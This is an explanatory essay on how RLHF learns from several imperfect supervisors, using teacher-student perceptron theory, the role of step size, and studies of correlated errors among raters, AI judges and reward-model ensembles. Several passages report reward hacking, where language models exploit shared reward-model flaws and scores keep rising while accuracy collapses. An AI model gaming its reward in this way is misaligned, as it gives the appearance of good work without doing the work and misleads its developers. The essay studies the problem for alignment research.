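# Training an AI on feedback from many imperfect supervisors or from one, and the role of the update step size

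## The question and the simple model that answers it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its answers. It is useful because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people have written. They then show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one each rater prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model from the first stage.

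The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. The trained reward model then stands in for the raters, and any errors it learned from them become part of the target. A language model trained hard against a flawed reward model can learn to exploit the flaws.

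Raters often disagree. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to compare the responses of AI agents that handle private information. Two people judging the same pair preferred the same response 78.1% of the time. Agreement is probably lower among raters in general, because the researchers removed careless annotators and kept only pairs on which most of a panel of AI judges had picked the same winner. *GDPval* (2025) found 71% agreement among professionals who compared work from their own occupation and spent more than an hour on each comparison.

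Part of this disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. In a repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and chose the same side in only 68.0% of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of what looks like disagreement between raters would remain with only one rater. Other disagreements are stable. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many of them to answer length, formatting, personal taste, and whether the model should have refused. Groups can also differ. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), Jha looked at 2,885 comparisons on which crowdworkers agreed among themselves and screened experts did too, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them.

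A common remedy is to collect several opinions and keep the majority opinion. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts from a pool of 16 judge each pair of research reports, and trained on the majority verdict. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard reward model then treats every label as if it came from the same kind of rater.

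A developer who collects such data must choose whether the labels come from one supervisor or several, and how far each label moves the learner. The second choice is the step size, which programmers call the learning rate. In the simplest model that contains both choices, several supervisors do better than one of equal skill when the step size is below 1, and worse when it is above 1.

### A known truth and several imperfect teachers

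With real raters, it is hard to measure how far a trained model is from the right answer, because nobody has the right answer written down. In the teacher–student method, the researcher instead chooses a rule, called the teacher, uses it to label random inputs, and trains a second system, the student, on those labels. Because the researcher knows the rule, they can calculate the student's error. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) give a modern account of the method in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* and credit its central equations to earlier work by Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler.

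*Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (Miyoshi and Okada, 2006) models a student that learns from K imperfect teachers, each of which resembles a true teacher to some degree. The student receives labels only from the imperfect teachers and never observes the true one, but the researchers score it against the true one.

Every party in this model is a linear perceptron, one of the simplest learning machines. It takes a list of N numbers, x, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. A perceptron is defined by its list of weights, which can be pictured as an arrow in N-dimensional space. The true teacher's arrow is A, the imperfect teachers' arrows are B_1 to B_K, and the student's is J. On input x, the true answer is the weighted sum A·x, teacher k supplies the label B_k·x, and the student outputs J·x. Miyoshi and Okada also allow random noise on every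 output, which could represent a rater's day-to-day inconsistency. Stable differences between raters correspond to differences between the arrows.

A teacher's accuracy R_B is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and A, so it is 1 for a perfect teacher and 0 for a useless one. The similarity q of two teachers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Miyoshi and Okada build a teacher by copying the true weights and flipping the sign of some of them. Flipping a random 15% gives R_B = 0.7, the value they use in their examples. If a second teacher has its own independent 15% flipped, their similarity is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In general, q equals R_B squared when the teachers' errors are independent, and a higher q means they share some errors.

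The student needs two numbers of its own. One is R_J, the cosine of the angle between J and A. The other is its length l, measured so that the true teacher has length 1. Length matters because the student has to get the size of the answer right as well as the direction. The generalisation error is half the squared gap between the student's output and the true answer, averaged over new inputs. Leaving noise aside, it is

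ε = ½ (1 − 2 R_J l + l²)

The three terms come from squaring the gap between the true answer, which has variance 1, and the student's output, which has variance l². The covariance of the two is R_J l. An imperfect teacher has length 1, so its error is 1 − R_B, or 0.3 in the example. A student that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5. A student with the same direction as the teacher but length 0.7 would have an error of 0.255, which is lower than the teacher's because making the answers somewhat smaller reduces the error when the direction is partly wrong.

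### Why so few numbers are enough

The student may have thousands of weights, and every example changes all of them, so it is not obvious that a few cosines and a length are enough to track its progress. Physicists face the same problem with a gas, which they describe by its temperature and pressure rather than by the position of every molecule. They call such summary quantities order parameters.

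The first of the argument's two parts is that chance averages out. Time t is the number of examples per weight, so with 2,000 weights, t = 1 means 2,000 examples. Each example then shifts the overlap between student and true teacher by about 1/2,000. Over 200 examples, the systematic part of those shifts adds up to roughly 0.1, while the random part mostly cancels and leaves about 0.007. With two million weights, the systematic part over the same interval of t is unchanged, but the random part falls to about 0.0002. As the number of weights grows, the overlap approaches a smooth curve that is the same on every run.

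The second part is that the equations close. An example affects the overlaps only through the outputs A·x, B_k·x and J·x, and for random inputs these are Gaussian variables whose correlations are given by the very cosines and length one is tracking. So the current values determine their own rate of change. Take the overlap r = R_J l. For equally accurate teachers it obeys

dr/dt = η (R_B − r)

where η is the step size. Starting from zero, r climbs towards R_B and closes the remaining distance at a rate set by η. The length has a similar but longer equation, which depends on K and q as well.

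Goldt and colleagues proved that real training runs stay within a constant divided by √N of such curves, though their proof assumes a bounded output function, which rules out the purely linear case. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) covers linear regression on Gaussian inputs, and its theorem does not require a small step size. This matters because a theory that held only for tiny steps would not apply at η = 1. N does not have to be enormous either. Miyoshi and Okada simulated students with 2,000 weights, and their results fell on the predicted curves. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) applies the same method to more elaborate networks and also reports excellent agreement at moderate N.

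### The update and the meaning of the step size

Training proceeds one example at a time. A random input x arrives, one of the imperfect teachers labels it, and the student changes its weights by this rule:

new J = J + η (v_k − J·x) x

Here v_k is the label from teacher k, and the bracket is the student's error measured against that label. Multiplying by x spreads the correction over the weights in proportion to how much each contributed to the output. This is gradient descent on the squared error, and engineers have used the rule since Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced it in 1960.

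The teachers can take turns in a fixed order, or the student can draw one at random each time. Miyoshi and Okada get the same equations either way, because there are far more weights than teachers and each teacher supplies about the same share of the labels over any short stretch of t. The student never gets two labels for the same input, so there is no vote like the one Lv and colleagues took. Any averaging over teachers has to happen in the student's weights, where one teacher's correction partly undoes another's.

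To see what η does, ask what the student would answer if the same input came round again. Miyoshi and Okada scale the inputs to length 1, so the new output is

new J·x = J·x + η (v_k − J·x)

and η is simply the fraction of the current error that one update removes. Suppose the label is 1.0 and the student's output was 0.2. With η = 0.5 the output moves to 0.6, halfway. With η = 1 it moves to exactly 1.0. With η = 1.5 it overshoots to 1.4, and with η = 2 it lands on 1.8, as far off as before but on the other side. Above 2 each update makes the error on its own example bigger, and the student's weights grow without limit.

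So with η = 1, the student fits the current example perfectly, regardless of how that changes its answers on earlier ones. Each example is a linear equation for J, and the update moves J to the nearest point where that equation holds. Repeating this for one equation after another is the Kaczmarz method for solving linear systems, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes. When teachers disagree, no single J can satisfy all their equations. *Randomized Kaczmarz with Averaging* (2020) explains that the full-step method cannot converge on such inconsistent systems, because it keeps jumping to satisfy the latest equation. Shorter steps reduce the jumping but also slow the learning.

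η is not directly comparable to the learning rate in a training script, because the two are equal only when inputs have length 1. In a linear model whose inputs have a squared length of 1,000, a learning rate of 0.001 already corresponds to η = 1.

### What the model assumes

The exact results depend on five assumptions:

- **Fixed teachers.** The arrows B_k stay put during training. A rater may be noisy from one label to the next, but her underlying standard does not move.
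- **Random inputs with no preferred direction.** Every component of x is independent and has the same variance, so a mistake in one weight costs as much on average as a mistake of the same size in any other.
- **Each example used once.** The student makes one update and discards the example. This is called on-line learning, as opposed to batch learning, where the student goes over a stored set of examples repeatedly.
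- **Constant step size.** η keeps the same value from start to finish, whereas practical training often follows a schedule.
- **One true answer.** All the teachers are imperfect copies of the same A.

The model also assumes that all the perceptrons involved are linear. *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (2007), a follow-up to the original work, calls linear perceptrons "somewhat special" among learning machines and finds different behaviour for other kinds.

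The last item on the list is probably the hardest to accept for human feedback. RLHF relies on the same assumption, though it usually goes unstated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify it as the premise that combining the labels of raters who disagree recovers a true signal. They think this is reasonable when one answer is clearly better and the raters share an idea of what they are judging, because disagreement is then mostly random error. It is much less safe for questions of value, or when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Those two raters have different true teachers, but the model assumes everyone has the same one.

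## What averaging removes from the supervisors' errors, and what it leaves

When the step size is very small, no single label moves the student far, and over many examples its weights settle at those of the average teacher, a perceptron in which each weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in B_1 to B_K. Larger steps add noise. Without that noise, the student performs exactly as well as the average teacher, whose performance depends on how much of their error the individual teachers have in common.

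### Three parts of a teacher

Each teacher's arrow splits into three pieces:

B_k = R_B A + C + E_k

The first piece points along the true teacher and has a fraction R_B of its length. C is the error that all teachers share, and E_k is the individual error of teacher k. The pieces are perpendicular to one another, as are the individual errors of different teachers, so their squared lengths add.

Accuracy and similarity fix the size of each piece. In units where every teacher has length 1, the first piece has squared length R_B². Two teachers have only that piece and C in common, so their similarity q must equal R_B² plus the squared length of C. The shared error therefore has squared length q − R_B², and the individual error takes up the rest, 1 − q. When q = R_B², as with the teachers built by independent sign flips, C vanishes. (In a small panel q can even fall below R_B², if the members'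 errors happen to lean in opposite directions. The split then breaks down, but the error formula below still holds.)

Averaging leaves the first two pieces alone, since every teacher has them. The individual errors partly cancel. K arrows at right angles, each of squared length 1 − q, add up to an arrow of squared length K(1 − q), and taking the mean divides that by K², which leaves (1 − q)/K. The generalisation error is half the squared length of the difference between the true teacher and the average one:

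ε = ½ [(1 − R_B)² + (q − R_B²) + (1 − q)/K]

The first term arises because the average teacher contains only a fraction R_B of the truth, so the correct part of its answers is too small. The second term is the shared error, which does not depend on K. Only the third term shrinks as the number of teachers grows.

With R_B = 0.7, a single teacher has an error of 0.30 whatever the value of q, but the benefit of adding teachers differs greatly between independent errors (q = 0.49) and largely shared ones (q = 0.8):

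| Number of teachers | Error at q = 0.49 | Error at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.045 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, three teachers remove more than half the error. With unlimited independent teachers, an error of 0.045 remains even though their average points in exactly the right direction. Each teacher has the wrong sign on a random 15% of its weights, so the mean across teachers is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 times the true weight. Every answer is 30% too small, so the error is half of 0.3 squared, or 0.045. Miyoshi and Okada find the same end point for a student with vanishing step size and many teachers. Its direction cosine with the truth reaches 1, while its length stays at √q, here 0.7.

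This part of the error shrinks all scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which of two answers scores higher. If the teachers' errors are independent, dividing the average by √q restores the right scale, and q can be estimated by comparing the teachers' labels with each other.

This repair does not work in the right-hand column. The shared error there has a squared length of 0.31, and even an unlimited panel's direction has a cosine of only 0.78 with the truth. The best possible rescaling shrinks the answers further and lowers the panel's error only from 0.20 to 0.194.

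Another way to express the floor is to count how many independent teachers a panel is worth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the formula for a committee of k evaluators whose biases have correlation ρ:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

For the linear teachers, ρ is the fraction of the error at right angles to the truth that the teachers share, (q − R_B²)/(1 − R_B²). At q = 0.8, ρ is 0.61, so three such teachers are equivalent to 1.35 independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to 1/0.61, or about 1.6. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for this equivalent number to discount samples of similar people.

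### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

The average teacher's error can also be written in terms of disagreement D, the mean squared gap between a teacher's label and the average label. In this model D = (1 − q)(1 − 1/K), and substituting it into the formula gives

ε = (1 − R_B) − D/2

The first term is the error of a single teacher, so averaging reduces the error by exactly half the disagreement D. Three independent teachers with R_B = 0.7 have D = 0.34, so averaging them lowers the error from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13, as in the table.

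This is a case of the ambiguity decomposition, a general rule that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995. For any set of numerical estimates, the squared error of their average equals the mean of their squared errors minus their mean squared distance from the average. The rule holds on every question, without assuming linear teachers or random inputs. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three people guess 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The average guess is 11, and the guesses' squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, with a mean of 6. The squared error of the average guess is 7 − 6 = 1.

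The squared error of an average is therefore never larger than the average squared error of its members. The average can easily be worse than the best member, as the guess of 11 would be if one of the three had said 10. Among panels whose members have the same average squared error, the panel whose members disagree most has the most accurate average.

Computing the disagreement D doesn't require the right answer, but D can't detect errors that all the judges share, so a panel can have low disagreement and still be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows this for panels of AI judges and reward models by treating each judge's error as the sum of a common part and an individual part. Averaging J judges leaves the common part's variance unchanged and divides the individual part's variance by J, while disagreement depends only on the individual part.

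Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can distinguish a bias that all the judges share from a real difference in quality. If every judge gives long answers one point too many, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better and the judges had no bias. Telling the two cases apart therefore requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, subtracting it from every judge's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, where it looks like a mistake the judges share. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because only the error the judges really share will then show up against both.

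In the linear model, too, the labels show how similar the teachers are to one another (q) but not how accurate they are (R_B). A large panel's agreement sets only an upper limit on accuracy, because R_B² cannot exceed q. If the teachers' similarity is 0.49, their accuracy is at most 0.7 and could be zero.

### When the teachers cannot represent part of the truth

Teachers may share an error because they all lack the means to represent something, even if they have no prejudice in common. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses such a case. Knowledge distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, and developers usually track progress by how closely the two match.

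Their model has only one imperfect teacher, and its networks are more complex than Miyoshi and Okada's. Each network has a layer of hidden units that pass weighted sums of the inputs through an S-shaped function, and it adds up their outputs. The true teacher has two groups of hidden units. One responds to a factor U1, a particular combination of the inputs, and the other to a factor U2. Both groups also respond to a third factor, U3. The imperfect teacher has the same layout without U3. The number δ sets how strongly U3 affects the true answer.

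Hara and Hino prove that δ has no effect on the course of training or on the student's error against its teacher at any moment, but that the student's error against the truth strictly increases with δ. The first part follows almost directly from the setup, since U3 never reaches the labels and so cannot influence a student trained on them. The gap between the two errors grows with δ at a rate roughly proportional to the number of hidden units in the true teacher, which is harder to foresee. U3 pushes all of those units the same way, so its effects accumulate, whereas independent influences would largely cancel.

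They also solved the equations numerically for true teachers with 2 to 12 hidden units and students with 1 to 8. The larger students matched their teacher to within an error of about 0.09. The gap reached about 0.27 with δ at its highest setting, 0.15, and 12 hidden units in the true teacher. Giving the student more units hardly changed the gap, because once a student copies its teacher perfectly, the gap equals the teacher's own error. A developer who checked only how well the student matched its teacher would conclude that training had succeeded.

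The analysis covers one missing factor and noise-free labels. The numerical work also sets several minor overlaps to zero to reduce the number of equations, but the proof that training does not depend on δ does not need that simplification. Hara and Hino contrast their result with Miyoshi and Okada's, where the teachers are scattered around the truth and a student with a suitable step size can surpass them. In Hara and Hino's setting, no step size helps, and neither would more teachers of the same design, because an average of functions that lack U3 also lacks it. If one of the K teachers did respond to U3, the student would learn that response at only 1/K of its strength.

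### Human raters

People's judgements contain both kinds of error, in proportions that vary with the subject. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects results from fields where panels give marks. Wine competitions look like a case of individual error. Among wines entered in more than three of thirteen competitions, 47% won gold in at least one, but 84% of those won nothing in another. Pooling the verdicts would at least prevent a lucky wine from being mistaken for an outstanding one.

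In a 2013 study by Chia-Jung Tsay, 103 professional musicians tried to pick the actual winners of past music competitions. Although 82.3% of them named sound as the important cue, they picked the winner only 25.7% of the time from sound alone, compared with 33% expected from guessing and 47.0% from silent video. The most likely explanation is that the original juries responded to how the performers looked. Sight may carry some real information about quality, but if the juries had mainly rewarded the playing, professionals listening to it should have beaten chance. A larger jury with the same habit would have reached the same verdict with more confidence.

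Research on judged sports supports this. In figure skating, marks for technique and artistic components should be largely separate, but they rise together in all four disciplines. Other work in the collection found systematic bias in whole panels of judges as well as in individual judges.

In the comparisons used for RLHF, a preference for length is a commonly suspected shared error. In the summarisation data used in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), the summaries that people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more of the original text. *Diverging Preferences* also found length to be a source of disagreement. These findings are compatible because raters can differ individually in how much they like long answers and still share an average preference for them. A longer summary may leave out less, so this shared preference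 may not be a mistake, and Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that the labels cannot be used to determine whether it is.

### AI judges

Language models now supply many of the judgements that people used to, and their shared errors are easier to measure because hundreds of models can answer the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

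Some of this agreement must come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. Averaging across a panel leaves these errors in place, as it does errors from shared training data. But Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after allowing for those factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

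*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was sometimes outvoted because other models agreed on a wrong answer.

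*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority verdict as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. On two other sets of sentences and on a test of preferences between answers, the nine judges' effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5.

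The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the first set, and its best member 71.8%. On the other three sets, the best member beat the panel by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels had compared them with the average judge, which they do beat, as the ambiguity decomposition predicts, although it is exact only for averages and just suggestive for votes. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't identify the best judge and has to choose one by other means.

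Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and the best of the stable methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would presumably make fewer mistakes. But the trend Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be less alike.

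By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli drew the human labels from the same pool whose majority defined the truth. Any mistake that most of the annotators made therefore counts as correct, and disagreeing with it counts as an error. His estimate also treats the annotators as interchangeable. People may well be more varied than language models, but we can't tell from these figures how much of their error they share.

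A natural remedy is to choose judges from different developers. Kohli found that this helped little. Judges from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44 and judges from different families 0.39, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a clearer difference and explain why it still made so little impact. They tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. They then counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that happens at a rate of

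p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate of joint mistakes expected by chance if the models had nothing in common. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. For two judges who each accept 20% of false claims, that should reduce joint mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. If both judges instead accepted only 15%, the rate would fall to 6.8% with ρ still at 0.36. In the data, joint mistakes were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but a second way of reading the models' verdicts gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a judge's family is a poor guide to choosing a pair.

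Gorbett and colleagues also found a partial solution to the problem that shared errors can't be detected from the models' judgments alone. They gave the models pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made a mistake together, even if nobody knows which claim is true. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the logic of the claims supplies the outside information. But the check catches only contradictions, so it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right. A well-trained judge rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its mistakes are of this undetected kind.

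Judges can also err in the same direction, all marking too high or all marking too low. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five AI judges with human experts on 302 responses. Four of the five gave higher scores than the experts, while GPT-5.4 was about one percentage point too strict. Averaging the five judges' scores would therefore still give a lenient result. Leniency can change which response wins only if it differs between responses. It would differ here because the scores were mostly deductions for errors, so a lenient judge tends to be one that overlooks mistakes, and it will overlook more of them in worse responses.

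### Combined reward models

Many developers train several reward models and average their scores, hoping that a language model will find it harder to exploit all of them at once. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 25 reward models for each task and size. They pretrained five networks from different random starting points and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. All 25 were about equally accurate on new comparisons of the kind they had trained on, but they disagreed about the answers a language model produced while optimising for one of them. Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those from the same run.

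Averaging the scores of five reward models took advantage of those differences. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of many sampled summaries, the result beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining. A larger reward model decided the winners, and it may have overstated the win rates because it was trained on the same data. Averaging reduced only the errors that differed between models, and further training brought out the errors that all five shared. All five gave high scores to the outputs that resulted. A language model trained for helpfulness on the combined score began to write about half its answers as lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short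 and left out numbers.

These habits have different origins. People slightly preferred longer summaries, so the reward models learned that preference at least partly from their supervisors, and training then exaggerated it. The raters showed no such preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models' preference for lists must have come from something other than the raters' choices, most likely from the way similar networks extend what they have learned to unfamiliar answers. Hiring more raters, or more varied ones, would reduce the errors in the labels but might not reduce this kind of error.

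*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem that it presents as an explanation of what Eisenstein and colleagues saw in their experiment. The theorem concerns n reward models produced independently by the same training process. As n grows, a language model trained optimally on their average approaches the one that would result from training on the process's mean reward. That is the best attainable language model if the mean is correct, but if the mean is biased, it is best only by the biased standard. In both cases the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. This is the square root of the 1/K in the linear model because it describes the size of an error rather than its square. The paper includes no experiments on combined reward models.

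The error left after averaging matters more when a system selects answers by their scores. A judge that overrates one answer in a thousand does little harm to an ordinary ranking, but a system that generates a thousand answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is likely to choose an overrated answer. Afrin and Shihab prove that, under standard assumptions about the distribution of errors, the expected overrating of the chosen answer is at most any constant offset plus the standard deviation of the panel's average error times √(2 log n), where n is the number of candidates. Adding judges reduces that standard deviation until only their shared error is left, while adding candidates keeps raising the bound.

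They also ran a small test with five reward models, which chose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The panel of five overrated its chosen solutions clearly less than single models did, and its choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did detectably better than a plain average. The model that wrote the solutions was very weak, with only 3% of its attempts correct, so the test had little room to show a difference in quality.

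*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a training run long enough to show the error that averaging leaves. Language models provided the reward by evaluating the learner's solutions to school mathematics problems. With a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. With several evaluators, the reward curve was smoother, as expected when individual errors cancel, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

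## How the step size decides whether disagreement helps

Each label pulls the student's weights towards one particular teacher, so they never quite settle at the average teacher's weights unless the step size is vanishingly small. Miyoshi and Okada calculated that at a step size of η = 1, this fluctuation adds exactly as much error as averaging the teachers removes, so the student does no better with several teachers than with one.

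### The equations

The student's progress depends on its overlap with the truth, r, its squared length, l², and one further quantity, s. This is its overlap with the imperfect teachers, averaged over all K of them, and it measures how closely the student's answers follow the labels. Miyoshi and Okada start the student with random weights of the same length as the true teacher's, so at t = 0 both overlaps are 0, l is 1, and the error is 1. From there,

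dr/dt = η (R_B − r)

ds/dt = η (1 − D − s)

dl²/dt = 2η (s − l²) + η² (1 − 2s + l² + σ²)

The equation for r is the one given earlier, and the equation for s has the same form but a different end point. A label from teacher k has an overlap of 1 with that teacher and q with each of the others, so its average overlap across all K teachers is q + (1 − q)/K. This average is the squared length of the average teacher, which equals 1 − D.

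The length equation comes from squaring the update. If e is the student's error on the current label, the update adds ηe times x to the weights. The new squared length is then the old one plus a cross term, 2ηe(J·x), and a squared term, η²e². On average e(J·x) is s − l², and e² is 1 − 2s + l² + σ², where σ² is the variance of any random noise on the label. (Noise on the student's own output has the same effect and counts towards σ².)

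Neither K nor q appears in the equation for r, so disagreement cannot change the student's overlap with the truth. It can affect the error, ε = ½(1 − 2r + l²), only through the length l, and for a fixed r, a greater length means a larger error.

The threshold at η = 1 follows from the length equation, where the terms containing s add up to 2η(1 − η)s. K and q affect the length only through s. When the teachers agree more, s is larger, and their labels reinforce what the student has already learned, which lengthens it at a rate of 2ηs. But the student's errors on the labels are also smaller, so its updates are smaller, which reduces the growth by 2η²s. At η = 1 these two effects cancel. Below 1 the reinforcement is stronger, so disagreement makes the student shorter, while above 1 disagreement makes it longer.

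When training has run long enough for all three quantities to stop changing, r equals R_B, s equals 1 − D, and

l² = q + (1 − q)/K + [η/(2 − η)] (D + σ²)

*High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (Collins-Woodfin and Paquette, 2023) analyzes the same kind of training mathematically and also covers inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

### The student's final error

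Miyoshi and Okada give the length and the overlap separately. Putting both into the error formula, and leaving out noise, gives a single line that they do not write down but that follows from their equations:

ε = 1 − R_B − D (1 − η)/(2 − η)

The term 1 − R_B is the error of one teacher. The fraction is positive when η is below 1, so disagreement lowers the student's error. It is zero when η is 1, so disagreement makes no difference. It is negative when η is between 1 and 2, so disagreement raises the error, which grows without limit as η approaches 2.

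Take three teachers with R_B = 0.7 and independent errors, so that q = 0.49 and D = 0.34. At η = 0.3 the fraction is 0.7/1.7 = 0.41, and the error is 0.30 − 0.34 × 0.41 = 0.16. At η = 1.5 the fraction is −0.5/0.5 = −1, and the error is 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64. The table adds a larger panel and one whose members share most of their errors:

| Step size η | One teacher | Three, q = 0.49 | Ten, q = 0.49 | Three, q = 0.8 |
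|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 1.8 | 0.30 | 1.66 | 2.14 | 0.83 |

Every column is 0.30 at η = 1. The panel of ten independent teachers gains the most from a small step and loses the most from a large one. With one noise-free teacher, the step size does not affect the final error, because some set of weights fits every label and the student converges to it at any η below 2.

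Step sizes above η = 1 make the student's direction less accurate as well as making its answers too large. With three independent teachers, the cosine between the student's direction and the truth is 0.82 at η = 0.3, 0.70 at η = 1 and 0.54 at η = 1.5. Even with its answers rescaled by the best possible factor, the student trained at η = 1.5 would have an error of 0.35, compared with 0.255 for a single teacher rescaled in the same way. It would also rank answers less accurately than any of its teachers.

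Random noise on the labels adds ½σ²η/(2 − η) to the error. The amount is the same for any number of teachers, so it doesn't change the threshold. If a rater contradicts herself from one day to the next, replacing her with several equally erratic raters doesn't reduce that part of the error under this rule. A smaller step reduces it, even with a single rater.

### Why the threshold is at 1

Hara and Miyoshi (2016), in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Ensemble Teacher Learning*, explain why several teachers are useful. Even a short interval of t contains a great many examples, so the student learns the average of what all the teachers teach. This holds for the overlaps, where departures in opposite directions cancel, but not for the squared term in the length equation, because squares are never negative and so cannot cancel.

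Suppose a student has just one weight, each label is a randomly drawn teacher's opinion of what that weight should be, and each update moves the weight toward the label by η times the distance between them. After many updates, the weight is a weighted sum of all the labels so far. The latest label is multiplied by η, the one before it by η(1 − η), the one before that by η(1 − η)², and so on. At η = 0.3 these coefficients are 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and so on, so the weight is an average in which older labels count less. At η = 1 the weight equals the latest label, and earlier labels have no effect. At η = 1.5 the coefficients are 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on. They still add up to 1, so the weight is right on average, but the sum overcounts the latest label and subtracts part of the one before it.

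The variance of the weight around the teachers' average is the variance of a single label times the sum of the squares of these coefficients, and that sum is η/(2 − η). Averaging n labels would multiply the single-label variance by 1/n, so a step of 0.3, which multiplies it by 0.18, does about as well as averaging the last 5.7 labels. A step of 1 doesn't reduce the variance at all, and a step of 1.5 triples it.

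The argument carries over to thousands of weights because each example changes the student in only one direction, that of x, and over one unit of t the examples cover each direction about once. Let V be the squared distance between the student and the average teacher. An update multiplies the student's deviation along x by 1 − η, which removes a fraction η(2 − η) of its square. It also adds the current teacher's departure from the average, multiplied by η, which contributes η² times D. Together,

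dV/dt = −η(2 − η) V + η² (D + σ²)
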